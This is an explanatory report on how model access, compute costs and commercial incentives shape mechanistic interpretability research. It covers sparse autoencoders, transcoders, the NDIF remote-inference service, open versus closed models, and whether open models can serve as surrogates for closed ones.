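# How commercial incentives and limited access shape mechanistic interpretability research

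## What mechanistic interpretability needs, and who controls it

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by finding the internal computations that cause its behaviour. Much of the current work concerns large language models, the networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers design a training process that adjusts billions of numbers (the weights) until the network predicts text well, rather than writing its abilities by hand. They mostly cannot describe the methods the resulting system uses.

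*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for understanding a network, which is that someone must be able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another goal, such as controlling it more precisely. The paper also gives an example of success. Researchers studied a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, and found that it relied on a Fourier transform, whereas a person might just add and carry.

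Mechanistic interpretability researchers need access to the network they are studying, which is a problem for the most capable models. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how access to these models, and to the computing power for studying them, is concentrated in a small number of firms and elite institutions. How much this matters depends on the resources the research needs.

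### The methods and their ingredients

A language model turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers and updates that list layer by layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Nearly every method in the field involves reading or altering activations.

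The linear probe is one of the simplest of these methods. A researcher records a model's activations on, say, a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier works on new statements, the activations carry information that tracks truth, and the researcher knows which direction in activation space to examine. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe finds only what somebody thought to label, and that it detects only a correlation, so the model may not use the information the probe finds.

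Finding concepts that nobody thought to label is harder. Single neurons are a poor place to start, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents far more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting those directions overlap. A feature is one such direction or pattern, which researchers take to stand for one concept. (The term is looser than it sounds. Sharkey and colleagues count the lack of a satisfying formal definition among the field's open problems.)

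A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train to recover those directions. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, write its encoder and decoder for an activation vector $x$ as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and the loss that training minimises as

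$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The encoder converts $x$ into a much longer list $f(x)$ of feature strengths. $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The decoder rebuilds $x$ by adding up feature directions (the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$), each in proportion to its strength. In the loss, the squared term is the reconstruction error and the next term is a sparsity penalty with weight $\lambda$. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each activation from a few of its many thousands of features. He and colleagues train a variant that penalises the number of active features instead of their total strength.

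The resulting set of features is called the model's dictionary. Making it takes a lot of compute because at each layer it typically has more parameters than the model does. The dictionary also loses some of the information in the model's activations. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-4, a closed model from OpenAI, in which researchers replaced real activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Only researchers with access to GPT-4's weights could have run this experiment.

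Researchers steer a model by changing its activations while it runs, for instance by strengthening one feature, and watching the output. In one study, He and colleagues, who work mostly at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, steered Alibaba's own Qwen3 models. They paired a request for hacking help with a refusal, recorded which features were active on the words of the refusal, and intervened on selected ones. The models moved towards refusing. This is better evidence than a probe can give, because the researchers changed the features and saw the behaviour change as a result.

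A sparse autoencoder describes what a model represents at some point in its processing, but not how the model computed it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed the transcoder to address this in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder has a similar structure to a sparse autoencoder and the same kind of penalty, but it is trained to reproduce the output of an MLP sublayer (one of the blocks in which the model does its computing) from that sublayer's input. The error term therefore becomes $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2$.

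The direct influence of one transcoder feature on a later one is the product of two factors. The first is how active the earlier feature is on the given input. The second is fixed once training ends, whatever the input. It is the dot product of two vectors, the one that the earlier feature writes with (its decoder vector) and the one that the later feature reads with (its encoder vector). A researcher can therefore learn something about a feature without running any text through the model. In GPT-2 small, an old and tiny OpenAI model, Dunefsky and colleagues looked up which tokens feed one feature most strongly and found "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are parts of European surnames, mainly Polish ones. Chains of these influences between features make up a circuit.

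Mechanistic interpretability needs a model's weights and activations, and enough compute to run the model and train the extra networks used to analyse it. Some questions also require checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developer saves during training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), for example, uses them to track how linguistic representations emerge and settle. Tracing a behaviour back to the text that produced it requires the training data.

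### What each level of access permits

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and inspect. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders use the model through a chat window or a programming interface (an API). Access can be divided into finer levels, and each level determines which questions a researcher can investigate.

| Access | What the researcher gets | Questions it permits | A question it rules out |
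|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Prompts in, text out | Can the product do this task at least once? How do people respond to it? | How probable was an answer that the model did not give? |
| Token probabilities | Text, plus probabilities for some output tokens | How much confidence does the model place in its answer? | Which features produced the answer? |
| Open weights | Weights, activations and the full output distribution, all open to alteration | Which features and circuits cause a behaviour? What happens when someone changes them? | When in training did a feature form? |
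| Open weights with data and checkpoints | The above, plus training text, training code and intermediate copies | When did a feature form, and which text produced it? | Does a closed commercial model use the same mechanism? |
| A developer's internal access | Everything about the company's own models, before release as well as after | All of the above, for a frontier model | Does a competitor's closed model use the same mechanism? |

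Much of this section follows *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that closed models cannot support mechanistic interpretability. Open-weight models "sometimes" can, according to the paper, because some questions also require the data or the training code, which only the most open model families, such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, supply.

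They criticise text-only access for other purposes almost as strongly. One problem is that the model can change during the research. In 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each had a March version and a June version, and the two versions' scores on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by as much as 60%. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can rerun the test on them. Another problem is that the prompt goes to a whole product, which surrounds the model with hidden instructions, filters and perhaps a web search, so an outsider cannot tell which part produced the behaviour.

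Researchers can use token probabilities to test things that a model's top answer doesn't reveal. For example, a story might describe a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. A researcher may want to know whether the model gives "leaves", which is unlikely but would work, a higher probability than "water", which would not. But Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now retired, that has offered probabilities for words the researcher chooses. They also know of no closed model that exposes its activations.

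The ability to read and alter a model's weights and activations is usually called white-box access, while someone who sees only outputs has black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives a model's owner examining its own system as the standard case of a white-box investigator. However, a developer could let outsiders use some white-box tools through an API while keeping the weights on its own servers, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues recommend in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

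### Constraint, cost and incentive

Complaints that companies distort interpretability research tend to conflate three influences that need different remedies. A constraint means the researcher cannot do the work. A cost means the work is possible but too expensive. An incentive means whoever holds the model could do the work, or allow it, but would rather do something else.

A grant cannot give an academic access to the activations of a closed model. For a large open-weight model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the obstacle is cost. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimate that the graphics processors needed to run it cost at least $200,000 if the model is compressed and $300,000 at its original precision, excluding servers. Public funding can cover some of this cost. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American service, gives researchers free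 access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models.

Funding may also affect which models researchers choose. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examined 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite AI models. Papers that acknowledged cloud or API credits from industry were less likely to use open-weight models, while those that acknowledged donated hardware or supercomputer time were more likely to. These associations cover all of science, with no separate figures for interpretability, and researchers who already wanted to use a closed model may be more likely to apply for credits. The pattern is still plausible, because free API credits make text-only access cheaper but don't give researchers access to activations.

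The neat division breaks down in one place. An outsider's constraint is usually some developer's decision, so behind "cannot" there is often an incentive.

The most obvious incentive is to protect trade secrets. Michaelov and colleagues attribute the growing scarcity of information about commercial models to competition between products. Charnock and colleagues note that an outsider can use log-probabilities, a standard form of token probabilities, to work out details of a model's size and architecture, so a company has a reason to withhold even the access described in the second row of the table. A company may also want to protect its reputation, since an outsider with deep access may find alarming behaviour and publish it. Providing access also takes staff time. Other reasons for secrecy are partly or entirely non-commercial, since stolen weights and leaked ways round a model's safeguards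 would help people who want to misuse it.

A company that has all the access it wants still chooses what to study partly by what is useful for its products. Interpretability might make training and inference faster, or help engineers correct faults in a model's reasoning, and a firm that sells the model will presumably favour research with such uses. This need not be bad for safety, because methods for controlling a model are useful to both customers and safety researchers. But research with no product use needs support within the company for some other reason.

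Regulators and investors push companies both toward and away from wider access. Charnock and colleagues expect wider access to raise the confidence of governments and customers, which gives companies a commercial reason to grant it. The pressure may be weak, however. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term, and on their reading black-box access alone would meet the lowest of its standards. Claims about interpretability can also substitute for access. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against AI regulation on the ground that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the black-box problem, a claim that Sharkey and colleagues call false. They also warn that corporations publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest. Several of them work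 in the industry themselves, at Anthropic (the developer of Claude), Google DeepMind and the interpretability company Goodfire.

None of this proves that commerce explains what the field studies. The main rival explanation is that researchers often pick small models because they are easier to understand. Sharkey and colleagues want interpretability to have a standard model to study, as biology has the fruit fly. It would be open, cheap, easy to use and trained by a process that others can repeat. Until now researchers have made do with networks like GPT-2 that meet some of those criteria. A related danger is picking tasks because they are simple to define and study, which makes interpretability look easier than it is. The same review calls this habit "streetlight interpretability", and releasing the weights of every model would not end it.

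Academic rewards, a non-commercial incentive, also matter. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that the interpretability community gives too little credit for demonstrating practical value, which leaves researchers with little reason to attempt it.

Ease, cost and constraint would each lead to a literature full of small open models, so telling them apart requires asking the same four questions of individual cases.

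- What did the researchers study? People inside a company face no constraint on their own models, so when they too pick a small one, secrecy is a poor explanation.
- What did they leave out? An omission counts as evidence of an incentive only if the researchers had the access and the money to do the work, and a method that stood some chance of succeeding.
- What did they release? A company can publish an account of its findings, the tools, the dictionaries, the weights, or any mixture of these.
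- Who can check the result? With the weights and the dictionary, a stranger can rerun the experiment on the same model. With the tools alone, the stranger can try the method on some other model, which tests the method and leaves the original finding where it was. With only the written account, readers have to take the company's word for it.

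## Academic papers and the small open models they study

Most academics can examine the internals of only open-weight models. These range from GPT-2 small, which runs on an ordinary laptop, to systems with a trillion parameters. Academic interpretability papers have mostly studied models near the small end of that range.

### What interpretability papers study

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct count. It starts with the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of interpretability research. It then excludes work from before 2019, papers without experiments, and papers that studied only closed models, custom models or models other than transformers (the standard design for language models). This leaves 184 papers.

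For each paper, they recorded the largest open-weight model studied and looked up its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. The scores came from two public leaderboards. A few models, mostly relatives of Google's early language model BERT, had no score, so the team estimated theirs from models of similar size.

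In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, the model studied scored below 40%, although much stronger open-weight models were available by then. The gap in size also grew. In 2019 and 2020, the median open-weight model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the interpretability papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

The count probably understates how much work goes into small models, because a paper that ran nearly all its experiments on GPT-2 and one check on a larger model was counted as a study of the larger model. On the other hand, a paper from the spring of 2023 had little chance to use a model released that year. The sample also reflects the preferences of whoever compiled the original survey. The team was building a service for studying large models, which gave it a reason to look for a gap. Its code and data are public, so anyone can redo the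 count.

That count is now two years old, and the more recent evidence about interpretability is piecemeal. In an abstract listed in the INTERPLAY Workshop's *Accepted Papers*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani write that knowledge of how language models encode linguistic information is still rooted in studies of BERT and GPT-2. They tested those models alongside newer ones, including OLMo-2, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats an earlier study's experiments on what a model does when its prompt contradicts a fact it has learned. It uses the original two models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, and adds Llama 3.1 8B, which is newer but not much bigger than Pythia 6.9B.

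Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million full-text articles from across science for model names and trained classifiers to separate papers that used a model from papers that only mentioned one. Among papers that used several model families, the group closest to AI research proper, 62.1% used Alibaba's Qwen in the first half of 2026, 41.3% Meta's Llama, 26.2% DeepSeek and 14.6% Google's Gemma. Llama's share had peaked at 58.7% in 2024. Interpretability papers are a tiny part of the total, and a paper counts towards Qwen's share even if Qwen was one of ten models in a benchmark table.

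### What researchers do with the weights

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how scientists use open models rather than which ones they choose. For each of eight open model families, the researchers took up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named the family in the title or abstract. Of these, 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 needed the models' weights. Many papers appear in more than one row of the table below.

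| Use | What the researchers did | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adapted a model to a task or subject with further training | 67% |
| Examination | Analysed weights, activations or other internal parts | 27% |
| Compression | Made a model smaller or cheaper to run | 27% |
| Modification | Changed a model in some other way, for example to resist jailbreaks | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Added general knowledge with a large body of new text | 8% |
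| Combination | Merged models, or joined a text model to an image model | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measured how models run on particular chips | 1% |

Mechanistic interpretability research mostly involves examining models. In one paper, researchers reverse-engineered a model's feed-forward layers to see how they build up a prediction. In another, researchers edited individual layers and found that a small change to one layer could produce unaligned answers about biotechnology and finance.

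Miller and colleagues reviewed 137 papers that used closed models. In almost all of them, researchers only prompted the models. The main exceptions were eight papers in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API. The team had to search for these separately. The fine-tuning service accepted a file of at most 512 MB and reported only the training loss, the validation loss and the accuracy on training tokens, so researchers could not see what had changed inside the model.

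These percentages show what research is lost when a model is closed. They don't measure how popular each kind of research is, because Miller and colleagues deliberately left out papers that only prompted an open model. Of the 258 papers, 49 use GPT-2, and Miller and colleagues note that state-of-the-art models have been closed since GPT-2.

### How much hardware a large model needs

Releasing the weights of a very large model does little for a researcher who cannot load them. At the usual precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so the 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 GB. A high-end data-centre GPU such as Nvidia's A100 holds 80 GB, so a researcher needs eleven of them to hold the weights, and storing activations takes additional memory.

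The table below repeats this calculation for other open-weight models. The parameter counts for GLM-4.7, MiniMax M2 and OLMo 3 come from the LLM Architecture Gallery's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*. The count for Kimi K2.6 comes from LifeArchitect's *models table*, which is less reliable.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | 80 GB GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 0.25 GB | 1 |
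| Pythia 6.9B | 6.9 billion | 14 GB | 1 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 32 billion | 64 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 |
| MiniMax M2 | 230 billion | 460 GB | 6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 355 billion | 710 GB | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 25 |

Storing each parameter in one byte halves these numbers. However, a compressed model's activations differ somewhat from the original's, which is a drawback when researchers are studying those activations. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights on each token. Qwen3 235B-A22B, for example, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters per token. This saves computation, but all the parameters still have to stay in memory because the next token may need any of them.

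Academics mostly have far less than this. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Even four of the 80 GB cards hold only 320 GB, and many respondents had cards with 24 or 48 GB. One professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only four 24 GB cards in a desktop computer.

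A model that needs eleven GPUs is harder to run than one that needs eight, because eight fit in one server while eleven require at least two servers with a fast connection between them. In the same survey, 41% of respondents said their institution's cluster didn't support work across several machines. One called the missing connection "a bummer for fitting any greater than 7B-parameter models".

Fifty people recruited through Twitter, Slack channels and word of mouth are not a representative sample, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), describes researchers who build prototypes on about one 48 GB GPU each and then share a handful of eight-GPU machines. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) gives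 GPU counts for 229 language-technology researchers in universities and companies. Of these researchers, 62% had fewer than eight GPUs, while 15 had access to 85.6% of all the GPUs reported.

Public computing narrows the gap for some researchers. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to operate a permanent version. But researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023, so new capacity may mostly reach people who already have some.

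### Running an experiment on somebody else's copy

Buying eleven GPUs makes little sense for a laboratory that needs them for only an afternoon. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) spreads the cost by keeping one copy of a large model loaded for many researchers to experiment on. They write their experiments with NNsight, a free extension of PyTorch, the standard programming library for neural networks.

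Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use a small experiment on Llama 3.1 8B as an example. A researcher gives the model the prompt "The truth is the" and wants to know what happens if three particular neurons in one layer become very active.

1. The researcher writes the intervention in a few lines of Python. One line sets the three neurons to 10 at the last token of the prompt, and another marks the model's output as a value to save. The researcher's computer needs a description of the model's structure but not its weights.
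2. NNsight does not run these lines straight away. It records each operation in an intervention graph, a diagram of which values the experiment reads, what it does with them and where it puts the results.
3. NNsight turns the graph into a text file and sends it to NDIF. If the model is spread over many GPUs, each GPU receives the whole graph and handles its own slice of the weights.
4. The server runs the model on the prompt and carries out the researcher's operations at the right points along the way.
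5. The server sends back only the values that the researcher marked. In this case the altered model produces a word such as "lie" where it would otherwise have produced "truth".

The graph has a simple mathematical form. The model's own computation is a graph $C = (V, A, E)$, where $V$ is the set of values, $A$ the set of operations and $E$ the arrows between them. The experiment is a second graph $C' = (V', A', E')$, and two sets of arrows join it to the model:

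$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

The arrows in $\mathcal{G}$ ("getters") carry values from the model into the experiment, and those in $\mathcal{S}$ ("setters") carry results back into the model. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so within a single run a researcher can use an activation from layer 5 to change layer 20, but not the reverse.

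Activations are large, so NDIF reduces data transfer by sending back only the marked values. Petals, an earlier system for sharing large models, sends activations to the researcher's computer for editing and then back again. NDIF performed about as well as Petals when researchers only ran a model and much better when they intervened on it. Compared with running the model on one's own cluster, NDIF adds a roughly constant communication delay but saves the time of loading the weights. In the team's tests, NDIF was faster for models of about 3 billion parameters and up.

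Sharing one copy of a model also requires preventing users from interfering with each other. An intervention graph lists a limited set of operations and leaves the stored weights unchanged, so the server can safely run many people's experiments on the same copy. Since 2021, Anthropic has had Garçon, an internal tool for examining large models. It lets researchers run any code they like, so each of them needs a separate copy of the model. Separate copies are expensive, although Anthropic's staff can use Garçon on Anthropic's own models.

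NDIF cannot give outsiders access to the internals of Claude or GPT-4, because it does not have their weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage companies to run similar services for their own models, which would be one way to provide the white-box tools Charnock and colleagues recommend.

### Models that come with their training data

Researchers with full access to a model's final weights still can't see how it developed during training. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, made the Pythia models to help researchers study this. It trained models of different sizes on the same text in the same order and published checkpoints from throughout training. The Allen Institute for AI, another non-profit, releases the training data and checkpoints of its OLMo models.

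Checkpoints let researchers watch a mechanism form. One example is the induction head, a component that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Researchers can find the head and switch it off using only the final weights, but with checkpoints they can also see when it appeared and whether the model became better at continuing repeated patterns at that moment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, devotes a chapter to such questions, including whether internal changes can forecast a model's later behaviour.

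The survey also covers tools that trace outputs back to the training data. One of them, OLMoTrace, finds the longest stretches of a passage written by an OLMo model that appear word for word in the model's training data. A match proves that the text was in the data but not that it caused the output, since the model might have written a common phrase anyway.

Other methods try to measure influence directly. One of them, TracIn, scores the effect of a training example $z$ on the model's behaviour on a test example $z'$ as

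$$\text{influence}(z, z') = \sum_t \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(w_t, z) \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z')$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights at checkpoint $t$, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate (the size of the training step) and $\ell$ is the loss, the model's error on an example. The gradient $\nabla \ell$ gives the direction to move the weights to increase that error. When the gradients for $z$ and $z'$ point the same way, a training step that reduces the error on $z$ also reduces it on $z'$. Adding up this effect over training estimates how much $z$ helped the model on $z'$. A researcher with an ordinary open-weight model has only the final weights and no list of training examples to test.

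The most convincing check on such an estimate is to retrain the model without the suspect text, but this can be expensive. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that four A100s could train Pythia-1B from scratch in 18 days, which a well-equipped academic group can manage. Pythia 6.9B would take the same GPUs 170 days. Only 17% of their survey respondents did any pre-training of models under a billion parameters, while 57% used their GPUs to analyse existing models. Controlled experiments on how training shapes a model will therefore stay small for a while, however open the model is.

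Most research that needs weights also uses models without this history. Miller and colleagues point out that none of the eight model families in their sample had openly available pretraining data.

### Who supplies the weights

Academics depend on others for nearly all of these models. Allen and Taufer cite the research group Epoch AI, which found that nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 came from industry and none from academia. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", including the professor's own.

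A company can stop releasing open weights at any time. For years, Meta's Llama models were the standard choice for researchers who wanted a capable open model. In April 2026, Meta introduced Muse Spark as the successor to Llama 4 but kept its weights closed. The *Hindustan Times* reported in August that Meta had released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, but a research group planning a three-year project can no longer assume that Meta's best model will have open weights.

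A withdrawal of this kind does not stop existing research, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Llama 3.1 will still run as well in 2030. But the models whose weights academics can inspect will gradually fall behind the ones the public uses. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the typical paper in every scientific field already used a model at least three years older than the paper itself. That lag may not matter to a biologist who needs a reliable image classifier, but three years is a long time for someone studying how current language models reason or deceive.

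Chinese companies have filled much of the gap. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) combined downloads, derivative models, performance and other measures, and concluded that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then pulled further ahead. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* shows that many more organisations released open models in 2025, but fine-tuned versions were increasingly based on models from five suppliers (Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek).

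Researchers outside China have been slower to switch to Chinese models. Dunivin looked at papers that used a single model family in 2026. After adjustment for differences such as research field, 37.1% of papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. American and European laboratories that lose Llama could use a Chinese model instead, but many may hesitate to do so.

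The new supply has two weaknesses for interpretability. The first is size. Some of the most capable Chinese models, at the bottom of the hardware table, are too large for a university group to load. Alibaba also publishes Qwen3 models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters, so small models are unlikely to run out soon. But academics may lack a model that is close to the frontier and also fits on their machines.

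The other weakness is that somebody has to pay to train open models. The Cornell essay notes that volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but training a large model costs a great deal in hardware and electricity. It suggests that Chinese industrial policy helps cover this cost, though it acknowledges that outsiders can only guess how much state support the companies receive. A government or company that gives models away for strategic reasons can stop when its strategy changes.

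### Cost, tractability and habit

Cost is an obvious reason why researchers study small models, and especially why they rarely study the largest ones, since almost no university group can run a trillion-parameter model. Trišović and colleagues also suggest that cost and technical difficulty may explain why the average model scientists adopted in 2024 was 6.9 times smaller than the average model developers built.

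Cost explains the bottom of the range poorly. Mistral 7B, released in autumn 2023, scores about 60% on MMLU and fits on a single 24 GB card that costs around $1,300. The typical respondent to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey has four GPUs and could run it easily. If money were the whole problem, papers would have moved to models of that size soon after they appeared, and far fewer than 60.6% would have used models scoring below 40%. Some of the delay is the time it takes to finish and publish a paper, but many of these researchers could probably have afforded a better model.

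Interpretability experiments can take far more compute than running a model once. A researcher looking for a circuit may test thousands of interventions, and training a sparse autoencoder for every layer further increases the compute needed. This favours a 7-billion-parameter model over a 70-billion-parameter one. It is a weaker reason to choose GPT-2 small over a 7-billion-parameter model, unless the experiment is very large.

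Tractability seems to explain the choice of very small models better than limited access does. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, few enough for a patient researcher to follow a computation through all of them. Researchers may also learn more from a complete account of a small model than from a vague account of a large one, at least if similar mechanisms occur in both.

Past use strengthens the preference for these models. A replication of the "competition of mechanisms" study had to use GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B because the original study did. It loaded them through TransformerLens, a library that handles the technical details for the models it supports. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and steering models, offers GPT-2 small, a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, and several models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families. A student who picks one of these can start work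 the same afternoon, and the resulting paper gives other students another reason to use that model.

NDIF makes it possible to test these explanations against each other because it removes most of the cost of working on a large open model but doesn't make the model easier to understand. If cost was the main obstacle, researchers who repeat the 2024 count should find many more papers on models with at least 70 billion parameters. If the papers are still about GPT-2, their authors probably chose it because they could understand it.

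## Whether an open model can stand in for a closed one

Some academics study an open model as a surrogate for a closed one, hoping that the findings carry over. Anthropic claims that sparse autoencoders find interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet and that people can steer the model with these features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examines these claims using Llama 3.1 8B, because the researchers had no access to Claude's internals. They assumed that their results would be "indicative, if not representative" of Anthropic's work.

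In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), who all work at Meta, tested when an open model can stand in for a closed one. They compared models at three levels: the answers they give (prediction), the parts of the input those answers depend on (attribution), and what happens inside the models (mechanism). An outsider can measure the first two through an API that returns token probabilities.

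### Reading a closed model through its probabilities

The main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes/no questions, each with a short passage. The model reads both and answers "true" or "false".

A language model ends its computation with a vector of activations $z$. Each token $t$ in its vocabulary has a fixed vector $u_t$, and the model gives that token the probability

$$P(t \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z \cdot u_t)}{\sum_s \exp(z \cdot u_s)}$$

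The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when a researcher subtracts the logarithm of one probability from another:

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true} \mid x) - \log P(\text{false} \mid x) = z \cdot (u_{\text{true}} - u_{\text{false}})$$

This quantity is the log-odds. It is positive when the model favours "true", and it grows with the model's confidence. It also gives the position of the hidden vector $z$ along one direction, which is a small piece of information about the inside of a closed model. (In practice the team added up variants such as "True" and "TRUE", which makes the last equality approximate.)

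To find out what an answer depends on, the team deleted one sentence of the prompt and ran the model again. The change in log-odds is that sentence's leave-one-out attribution:

$$\Delta \ell_i(x) = \ell(x) - \ell(x_{\setminus i})$$

They measured agreement between two models as $r^2$, the squared correlation between their log-odds or between their attributions. An $r^2$ of 1 means one model's values are an exact linear function of the other's, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

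The eleven models form 55 pairs. The team ran four Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B on its own hardware. It lacked the computing capacity to run three larger Llama models, so it used them through an API and treated them as closed. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, are actually closed. Claude and GPT-5 are missing because they don't provide the necessary probabilities, so the method doesn't work on some of the models that people most want to understand.

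### An invented example of agreement for different reasons

Suppose a shop uses two models to sort emails into complaints and other messages. Model A relies on the word "refund" and model B on the word "broken". Here are invented log-odds for one email, where a positive number means "complaint".

| Text of the email | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "The kettle arrived broken and I want a refund" | 4.0 | 4.2 |
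| The same email without "broken" | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| The same email without "refund" | 0.3 | 4.0 |

For model A, the attribution of "refund" is 4.0 − 0.3 = 3.7 and the attribution of "broken" is 0.2. For model B, the two values are swapped. If the remaining seven words make no difference to either model, the correlation between the two models' attributions is close to zero.

Suppose the shop has 100 emails, including 49 complaints that contain both words and 49 thank-you notes that contain neither. The other two are "Thanks for the quick refund", which only model A calls a complaint, and "My old kettle was broken, so I love this one", which only model B calls a complaint. The models agree on 98 of the 100 emails, but a researcher who explained model B by studying model A would give the wrong reason for nearly every complaint model B identified.

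### How well real models agree

On BoolQ, the median $r^2$ across the 55 pairs was .718 for predictions and .451 for sentence attributions. When the team deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement on attributions fell to .168. Across seven test settings, including other question sets, agreement on predictions was higher than agreement on attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons.

An earlier abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* stated that prediction agreement "substantially overstates" agreement in behaviour, and that models that give the same answer often differ in why they give it. A later revision qualifies this comparison. Any two competent models give high log-odds to most questions whose answer is "true" and low log-odds to most of the others, which alone produces a strong correlation between their predictions. This doesn't inflate the correlation between attributions, because each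 attribution is the difference between two log-odds for the same question. A fairer comparison uses only questions with the same correct answer.

| BoolQ questions compared | Median agreement on predictions | Median agreement on attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | .718 | .451 |
| Correct answer "true" | .498 | .428 |
| Correct answer "false" | .407 | .429 |
| Correct answer "true", both models right | .214 | .559 |
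| Correct answer "false", both models right | .197 | .508 |

The original claim was too strong. Most of the gap disappears once the correct answer is held fixed. When both models answer correctly, the gap reverses, and they agree more about which sentences matter than about how confident to be.

Chlenski and colleagues estimated that two models would score about .175 on attribution agreement if they gave the same answers and treated the question differently from the passage, without responding to what each sentence means. Random variation between runs would allow a score of at least .913. The observed score of .451 is far from both, so the models share some of their reasons and differ on many others. Agreement on predictions is also a good way to choose between surrogates, since the pairs that agreed most on answers nearly always agreed most on attributions.

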